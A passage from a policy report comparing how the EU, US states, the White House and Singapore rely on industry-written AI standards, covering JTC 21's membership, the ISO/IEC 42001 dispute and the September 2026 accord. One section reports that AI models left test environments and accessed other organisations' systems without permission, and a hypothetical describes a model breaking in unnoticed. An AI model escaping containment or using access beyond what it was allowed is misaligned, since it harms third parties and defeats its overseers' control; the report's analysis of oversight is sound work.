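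In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these texts and free copies would harm their commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public's interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests, so the Commission had to disclose the standards.

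The Commission has since accepted more responsibility for the process, at least in words. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as private bodies and said the Commission was "not responsible for the content they produce". A year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting. It still said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content if the text followed the correct procedure and matched the law.

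The Commission also read the second judgment narrowly. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, so the judgment gives the public no right to see them. That is a fair reading of the ruling, which concerned finished standards, but the court did not reject a right to see the earlier documents either. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from April, notes that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. For now, citizens have a right to read an AI standard only once it is finished, when it is too late to change that version.

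### Who sits on JTC 21

Two published accounts of JTC 21's membership seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people described, by themselves or others, as taking part. Corporations and consultancies employed 78 of them, or 55%.

| Group | People found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
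| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025.

Each method has a serious weakness. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were registered. If exactly 200 were registered, including all 143 people it counted, the true share for corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Its figure may also be somewhat too high, because consultants can advertise their membership to attract clients, while civil servants have less reason to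 mention theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

The questionnaire is harder to evaluate because its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission didn't tell the Ombudsman how many people answered. A trade union representative chairs the task group that sent it, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics on the subject. Two months before the questionnaire, it had written that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

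The word "independents" might explain much of the disagreement. A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose that label even if a technology company pays for their time. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had chosen it, corporations would make up 38% of the sample and everyone else 62%, which is consistent with the Commission's claim. So the two sides may mostly agree about who takes part and disagree about how to classify consultants. As with FINOS's consultants, it would help to know who pays for their time.

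The membership lists that some national committees publish are better evidence, because they don't depend on LinkedIn and the national bodies have the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain. The sample is only three countries, chosen because they publish their lists, but it includes some of the most influential national bodies.

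Head counts also don't show how few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow its work in practice and at most five write the standards. To judge a company's influence, one would need to know who those five were.

### How insiders say companies gain influence

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. Some described companies with representatives in several national delegations. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and some sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them where they have no office. In meetings, speakers are identified by name and country, not by employer or client. One expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make similar points. The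 expert later realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen experts from one company, sitting in different national delegations, defend each other's comments.

A working group decides by consensus, so a chair who doesn't know that the experts behind seven similar comments share an employer may count the comments as broad agreement among countries. This resembles the steel companies' plan to pack the fire protection meeting, except that these experts are presumably qualified and do speak in the debate.

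Microsoft's role in the national delegations also drew criticism. Its employees regularly led at least three of them, including Ireland's, and it hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored another plenary in Turin that November. Delegation leaders have to present their national committee's agreed position rather than their employer's, but they have some choice in how they present it. One expert said a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

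Smaller participants described simpler obstacles. Experts typically pay for their own travel, and someone at a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. EU law entitles certain consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations to take part. They receive public grants but have no vote.

The interviewees also said that large companies prefer to settle questions at the international level, where fewer civil society groups take part. A Huawei vice president chaired SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, at the time. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international texts, and six worked for companies. Europe's drafters therefore often began with a text that company employees had edited, which gave companies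 a considerable advantage because a first draft determines much of the final standard.

Another complaint concerned the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models could attend special workshops with the academics and other experts who led the drafting, but other groups could not. One expert from a non-profit feared the code would influence later standards.

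The Commission responded to these complaints by saying that the Irish standards body had chosen the Dublin venue and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. It called industry's large share a "functional feature" of technical work and argued that companies are the main users of the standards. It also said that civil society has more experts here than in work on other product safety laws. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had gone beyond their usual practice by setting up a public website and a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

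Companies also have a reasonable case for international standards. A developer that sells the same system in Europe, Japan and Canada would like to test and document it once, and so would its customers. An Oracle executive wrote that the company would ensure standards were "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". Hallensleben, however, said that many participants favour best practice over enforceable requirements.

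JTC 21 also has some internal counterweights. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small AI vendors may want light requirements just as much as large ones do, so this leadership role protects competition more than it protects the public. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN and CENELEC's article *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental coalition ECOS apparently only monitors the work, so environmental concerns lack an active advocate here too.

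The interviews contain a plausible account of how companies get the standards they want, but they mostly lack examples of specific clauses that changed as a result. The exception is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which the companies lost.

### Why the Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies hold or are seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. If the EU had accepted the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, those companies could have used the same system to comply with that article. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" for the EU to accept it. A Microsoft employee edited the standard at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor for this subject.

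The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for two reasons, one of which was its definition of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If software that ranks job applicants puts women lower than equally qualified men, a company using ISO's definition could weigh the chance of a fine against the profit from selling the product soon. Under the AI Act, the company has to reduce the risk to the women even if it would never lose money.

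The other reason was that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI activities in general, while Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk product complies with the law. A company could manage its AI activities well and still sell a system that breaks the Act. Hallensleben said that one refers to an organisation and the other to products, and that they "do not fit together very well".

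JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. That work produced EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC described in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard to support the AI Act.

This is good evidence that public officials can refuse a private standard, even one with powerful supporters and many users. The Act gave officials a definite benchmark, which is the first thing Carpenter and Moss ask for, and the officials compared the text with it. But experts inside JTC 21 had also objected, and without them the Commission might have found the problem later. The Commission refused the standard because it conflicted with the wording of the law. A standard that used the right definition of risk but set a weak test for bias would be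 harder to refuse, since the Commission says the standards bodies should decide technical content.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's technology department and research centre reviewed all the draft AI standards. They used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for product standards in general. Its criteria include whether a requirement is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and whether someone else could repeat a test and get a result that shows compliance objectively. The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

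This review was useful because JTC 21 could still change the drafts. The Commission had previously hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess standards, but it confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Ernst & Young has staff on JTC 21 and works for companies that the standards affect. A dozen officials is a small team for such a large set of documents, but unlike Ernst & Young, they have no clients with a stake in the standards.

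Under the decision on ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate may still show that a vendor manages its AI work carefully, but it does not create a presumption that the vendor meets Article 17. A bank that accepts the certificate as evidence of compliance with EU law makes a mistake the Commission has warned about since at least January 2025.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested rules similar to those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

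The Commission replied in February 2026 that those rules would not work for standards. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the rule exactly, but JTC 21 could still require experts to disclose their employers and clients without excluding any of them. The American Society of Civil Engineers defends much the same approach in its own field.

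When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the minutes and the experts' affiliations, the Commission also said that it could not release them because it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing where the experts worked. The claim about affiliations seems to be true, because the platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert. The claim about the minutes is less convincing, because JTC 21 uploads them to that platform and five officials in the responsible unit can log in to it.

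The committee's secrecy rules are also slightly narrower than their critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted a code of conduct under which participants must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". In the Commission's fuller quotation, this applies when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless those other participants consent. Experts may still read the rule cautiously, as one evidently did in saying they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

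Anjinho found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026. European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and added "a series of suggestions" on how to do so. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

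The Commission met the Ombudsman's standard of good administration, and she had inspected documents that outsiders cannot see. But she did not decide whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding, so their practical effect depends on whether the Commission requires disclosure in its next request. It already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part. It could ask them to include the number of experts by employer and funder, and publish the figures.

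### Late standards and a postponed law

The standards are late. The first deadline was April 2025, sixteen months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month those rules were due to take effect.

| Date | Event |
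| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | It issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a faster procedure |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity go to public enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | A new EU law postpones the high-risk rules |
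| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard known to have reached the Official Journal. It was cited there three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) only reached public enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have under eight months to use it before the first rules apply.

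The EU postponed parts of the AI Act partly because the private committees writing its standards missed their deadlines. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection as a result. The recitals of the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), give the late preparation of standards as one reason for the delay.

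Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were delaying JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. The delay did give companies more time before they had to comply, but that doesn't prove they caused it deliberately. The quality management standard was also the first to be ready, despite having the longest known dispute, which counts against a simple version of this theory. The difficulty of the work probably explains some of the delay, because nobody had written harmonised standards on fundamental rights before. Commercial conflict may also have contributed, as Simcoe found with internet standards, but nobody has separated the effects of the two for JTC 21.

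The attempt to catch up also weakened one of the safeguards. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that if a public enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments in the standard's next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

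Even if a consumer group that hears about a standard only at the enquiry identifies a serious flaw, the Commission may still cite the flawed version, and companies can then use it until the committee revises it. Four months after the announcement, the Commission told the Ombudsman that anyone could comment during the enquiry and listed this among the protections for fundamental rights. That was accurate, but comments protect people less when they cannot change the current text. This makes the Commission's own assessment more important, and it would help if officials read the deferred comments before deciding whether to cite the standard.

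The law that postponed the high-risk rules also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. These standards could spare a medical device maker from keeping two sets of records. The requirement also increases the EU's dependence on a system that has delivered one cited AI standard in more than three years.

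### Common specifications written by the Commission

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own detailed rules as an alternative to these standards. These rules, called common specifications, create the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may write them only if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if there is no cited standard on the subject and none is expected within a reasonable time. It must consult an advisory forum that includes industry, small companies, civil society and academics, and representatives of the member states vote on the text.

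The main argument for using this power concerns who should make political choices. A technical committee has no special authority to decide questions of fairness, such as how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject older applicants than younger ones. Commission officials answer to elected politicians, people can request their documents under EU law, and the finished text is free to read. A company would also find it harder to conceal its influence by working through several national delegations, although it could still lobby the Commission directly. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage, but that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

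One argument against having the Commission write common specifications itself is that it would need more expertise. A dozen officials could review JTC 21's drafts, but writing a test for attacks on AI systems would take more people, and many of those who know how to do it work for companies. The Commission says it values the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. Common specifications would also remove a check, because at present one body writes the text and another decides whether it is good enough. If the Commission did both, only the member states and the courts could correct its mistakes.

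In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. This caution reduces the pressure on CEN and CENELEC to meet deadlines and on companies to compromise, because both have more reason to do so if they believe that officials will otherwise write the rules.

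The Commission could leave cybersecurity testing to engineers and itself write a short specification on how to measure discrimination and what difference between groups requires action. EN 18286 already covers quality management, so Article 41 no longer applies to that subject. For subjects still in draft, the Commission would have to argue that a standard was not coming within a reasonable time or, once it had the standard, that the text neglected fundamental rights. The second argument requires staff who understand both the statistics and the law, and the Commission would need them before the drafts arrive.

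## How the United States and Singapore rely on industry-written rules

EU officials compare each private AI standard with the law before they give it legal effect. American officials have no single such procedure. An agency may choose a private standard, a legislature may name one in a statute, or the government may let companies write their own rules. Singapore's financial regulator writes its own guidelines and has an industry consortium explain how to follow them.

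### Private standards in federal regulation

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to carry out their policies using technical standards from private "voluntary consensus" bodies, unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses a government standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget, whose Circular A-119 contains guidance on applying the Act.

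Under the policy, the agency still decides how much protection people need, then judges whether a private standard provides it. The Circular lets an agency treat a standard as impractical if it is inadequate for the agency's purpose, so an agency could refuse a weak AI standard if its staff recognised the weakness.

The Circular also limits which bodies get the preference. Its 2016 revision requires a voluntary consensus body to be open to interested parties, balance their interests so that none dominates, follow published procedures, hear appeals, and seek general agreement. The Frontier Model Forum would probably fail this test because only developers of the most advanced models can join. FINOS is harder to classify because anyone may contribute to its framework, but banks and consultancies employed all five of the original maintainers. An agency may still use a text from a body that fails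 the test, but the body cannot claim the preference that the Act gives to consensus standards.

To put a private standard into a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments and considers them before it decides. Tran and colleagues review mixed evidence on how well this works. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, but later studies with more data found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had such influence. In an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Comments at least create a public record that critics can use to challenge the rule in court.

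A federal regulation can refer only to the edition of a standard that the agency approved. If the standards body later publishes a weaker edition, the regulation doesn't change unless the agency approves that edition too. This avoids the problem with Nevada's payment card law, but it also lets rules go out of date. Some federal workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s, while FINOS published three versions of its AI framework in about sixteen months.

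As a compromise, Congress passed a law in 2008 that made a private toy safety standard from ASTM International compulsory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days, unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. A legislature could use the same method for an AI catalogue if the regulator had enough experts to assess each revision within 90 days.

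The public can usually read a standard once it is part of federal law. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org, one of the two organisations in the EU case on access to standards, to post these standards online for non-commercial use. As in Europe, this does not give anyone a right to see the private drafts.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026 leaves far more to industry. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had been negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models since at least July. The two-page accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities by the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

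Each company that signed the accord promised four layers of controls and audits. The accord's text set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table takes its summary of the terms from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

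| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
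| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The wording about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their intended environments.

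The accord creates no legal duty. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). That is a lot to expect of competitors who may all save money by overlooking the same weakness.

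A company that breaks a public promise could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over false statements that affect its share price. But these cases depend on what the company said, and a vague promise is hard to prove false. Duball also notes that Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

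The best argument for the accord is speed. European committees have produced one cited AI Act standard in more than three years, while the six companies are supposed to have auditors and minimum standards within about four months of signing. Duball calls the accord a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

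The accord would be a step towards capture if Congress or the White House required less of the companies because of it. That would be difficult to show at present, because Trump already opposed federal legislation and the signatories accepted in the text that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The evidence would be stronger if the companies later cited their own audits as a reason to reject a bill.

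### Who writes the minimum standards

The companies apparently write the minimum standards themselves. The White House said the signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", but did not say who would draft them, according to the statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" and Stan's description of the dates as commitments by "each company" suggest six separate documents rather than a shared one.

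The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared safety standards and best practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They could use those meetings to agree on a common minimum, but the accord does not entitle outsiders to take part, and none of the December dates is for a shared text.

Nobody outside the companies has an announced duty to review the standards before they take effect. The external auditor comes closest, but the accord calls only for an assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An auditor can make that assessment without judging whether the controls are adequate.

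Suppose one developer's standard bans all internet access while a model is being tested, and another's allows it but requires an employee to read the activity log every Friday. If both companies follow their own rules, both auditors can report that the controls work, even though the second company's model could break into another organisation's computers on a Monday and go unnoticed until Friday. Someone has to judge the standards themselves as well as whether companies comply with them.

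The board committee could make that judgement, since its members are supposed to be independent. But directors owe their duties to the company, and they may know little about testing models. They also have a reason to accept a standard that is cheap to meet if the harm would fall mostly on other people.

The government could also review the standards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The task force formally began work on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. That deadline is twelve days after the minimum standards are due. The working group could ask to see the standards in those twelve days, but the administration has not said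 that the group will do so, or that it could make a company change them.

The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". If the advisers said how strict controls should be, outsiders would have a benchmark for judging the companies' standards. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

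### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Two of the clearest criticisms of the accord came from people in the auditing business. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to deal with conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then publish a favourable report.

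Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships, publish their methods, and undergo independent checks on the quality of their work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules on auditors, arguing that a credible market would protect the public and careful auditors whom others might undercut.

The second reason is commercial, and both critics have an interest in the outcome. Schellman sells the accredited services that Desai discusses, as Fortune discloses. Stricter entry rules would help established firms win work and charge more. They might also exclude small research groups that know how to test a model for dangerous abilities but lack accreditation. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that smaller developers need an affordable process.

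The critics' interest is a reason to question their remedy more than their criticism, because readers can check the criticism against the accord. The accord asks for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but sets no criteria for independence. The developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the findings, so customers may learn only that an audit took place.

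Congress ended a similar arrangement for company auditors in 2002, but the accord provides no public inspector for AI auditors. A buyer who receives an audit report from one of the six companies should therefore ask what the auditor examined, what it left out, and whether it sold the company other services.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, turns some of a company's own promises into legal duties. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes training after the main run, which partly addresses Ball's objection to such thresholds.

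A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects. One is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Others include its use of outside assessors, its security, and its response to serious incidents.

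SB 53 does not name an industry body or define consensus. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, NIST guidance, or the Frontier Model Forum's reports on testing. It could also explain that it considered a Forum practice and chose a different one. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to these texts but does not require California to approve it.

Once the developer publishes its framework, however, it must follow it. Suppose it commits to having an outside team test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If it then releases a model without that test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

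This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework. Publication counters this incentive, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the documents and ask why one company tests less than another. How much this helps depends on whether people read them.

Other provisions of SB 53 make violations easier to discover. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The accord's four layers have no equivalent of that disclosure.

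The state still has much to decide about how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that those choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The attorney general could usefully ask developers which industry practices they rejected and why. The answers would show whether developers read "industry-consensus best practices" as requiring them to compare their work with others' or just to fill in a section under that heading.

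### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans several uses of AI, such as building or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST AI 600-1, the guide to generative AI risks. It can rely instead on another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify. The Act does not make clear whether the FINOS catalogue or the Cyber Risk Institute's framework would, so a court might have to decide.

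The Texas defence refers to the latest version of NIST's AI 600-1, so federal officials can change the defence by revising the guide. If NIST removed a risk from the guide to comply with White House policy, a company could ignore that risk and still claim to follow the current version. If NIST added new practices, the defence could become harder to use. The toy safety law gives a regulator time to reject a revision, but the Texas law has no such step.

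However, the defence probably does little harm to the public because the Act covers so little. Unequal results alone do not prove a violation, so an employer whose hiring tool unintentionally rejects more women than men may not need the defence. A rejected applicant can still sue under federal employment law.

Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches goes further in one respect by giving companies a defence against negligence and similar claims by victims if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks. These include private texts such as the Center for Internet Security's controls, and the payment card standard when the company combines it with another listed framework. When a framework changes, a company has a year to conform to the new version. A mistake in one of these texts could deprive a victim of compensation, which gives a legislature a much stronger reason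 to examine the text first.

Colorado once offered the best-known AI safe harbour, in a 2024 law on discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado would have accepted the ISO standard for a different purpose from Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, for which the European Commission considered it unsuitable.

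That version of the law never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review, and drops both the requirement for a risk-management programme and the defence tied to it. A vendor that still advertises ISO certification as protection under Colorado's AI law is relying on the old version.

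### Singapore's guidelines and handbook

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, keeps more of the decision for itself. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on how financial institutions should manage AI risk. MindForge, an industry consortium, has since published a handbook to help institutions apply them. The law firm Linklaters lists banks, insurers, capital markets firms, industry associations, and technology and consulting partners among the participants.

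MAS had used this division of labour before. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. It then set up a consortium, which between 2020 and 2023 produced methods and software for applying them. MindForge's first phase ended in May 2024 with a paper on generative AI in banking, and its second phase led to the handbook.

The executive edition of the handbook covers 17 "considerations", which include keeping an inventory of an institution's AI uses, testing each use before deployment, and controlling later changes. Together, these three practices largely overlap with FINOS's version-pinning control. MindForge also planned a detailed guide to each practice and a volume of case studies from individual institutions.

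None of the 17 headings in Linklaters' summary mentions customers or fairness. Two cover whether an AI use, or the data behind it, is compatible with ethical, regulatory and organisational standards, which a bank could interpret broadly or narrowly. This matters less than it would if the handbook were the only guidance, because MAS addresses fairness in its own principles and in the proposed guidelines.

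An institution that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no fine for that alone, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the institution's risk. A bank could use methods outside the handbook, and would then explain to MAS how it met the guidelines. If the handbook recommended a weak test, MAS could criticise the test during supervision, revise its guidelines or issue a binding notice.

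In Singapore, the supervisor that convened the consortium also wrote a text that people can use to judge the consortium's work. The US Treasury, by contrast, released the Cyber Risk Institute's framework without its own supervisory guidelines on what the framework had to achieve.

The arrangement still depends heavily on MAS. Linklaters does not list a consumer group among MindForge's participants. MAS had worked with the industry for years before it proposed the guidelines, so companies had an early chance to influence both the guidelines and the handbook. MAS also has a mandate both to supervise Singapore's financial centre and to develop it. If MAS were reluctant to burden the industry, the public would have few other ways to correct a weak handbook.

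### How these arrangements compare

The table runs from the arrangement in which the public authority decides most to the one in which it decides least.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who reviews | Legal effect | How to correct a bad rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's guidelines and handbook | MAS writes the guidelines; the consortium writes the handbook | MAS, with public comment on the guidelines | Supervisors consider the guidelines; the handbook is optional | MAS revises the guidelines or issues a binding notice |
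| Federal regulation that cites a private standard | A private standards body | The agency, after public comment | Binding in the approved edition | The agency changes the regulation, or a court strikes it down |
| Texas safe harbour | NIST or the drafters of another recognised framework | The legislature chose NIST's guide; no state body approves new editions | A defence against the attorney general | The legislature amends the Act |
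| California's SB 53 | Each large developer | No prior approval; the attorney general can enforce | The developer must follow its published framework | The developer revises it, or the legislature sets stricter terms |
| White House accord | The companies | Their own auditors and board committees | None of its own | The companies change it, or Congress legislates |

These arrangements can also affect one another. If the accord's six signatories agreed in 2027 that a model under test must have no open internet connection, large developers in California would have an obvious industry practice to discuss in their frameworks. Any developer that adopted it would have to follow it or publicly revise its framework. A company in Texas might argue that the signatories' text was a recognised framework.

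If the signatories chose the weekly log check instead, that weaker rule could gain legal force in the same ways. A federal agency would have good reason not to give it the preference that consensus standards receive, because outsiders had no part in writing it. California's attorney general could enforce the log check but could not use SB 53 to demand a stricter control. A Texas judge might be the first public official to decide whether the text deserved any legal weight.

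## Setting conditions before relying on a catalogue

A buyer and a regulator can both use a one-sided catalogue if they decide beforehand what to add to it. A buyer can make up for many of the catalogue's faults in its own contract. A regulator's endorsement affects people who have no contract with anyone involved, so the regulator needs to check both the catalogue and how the consortium writes it.

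### A procedure for buyers

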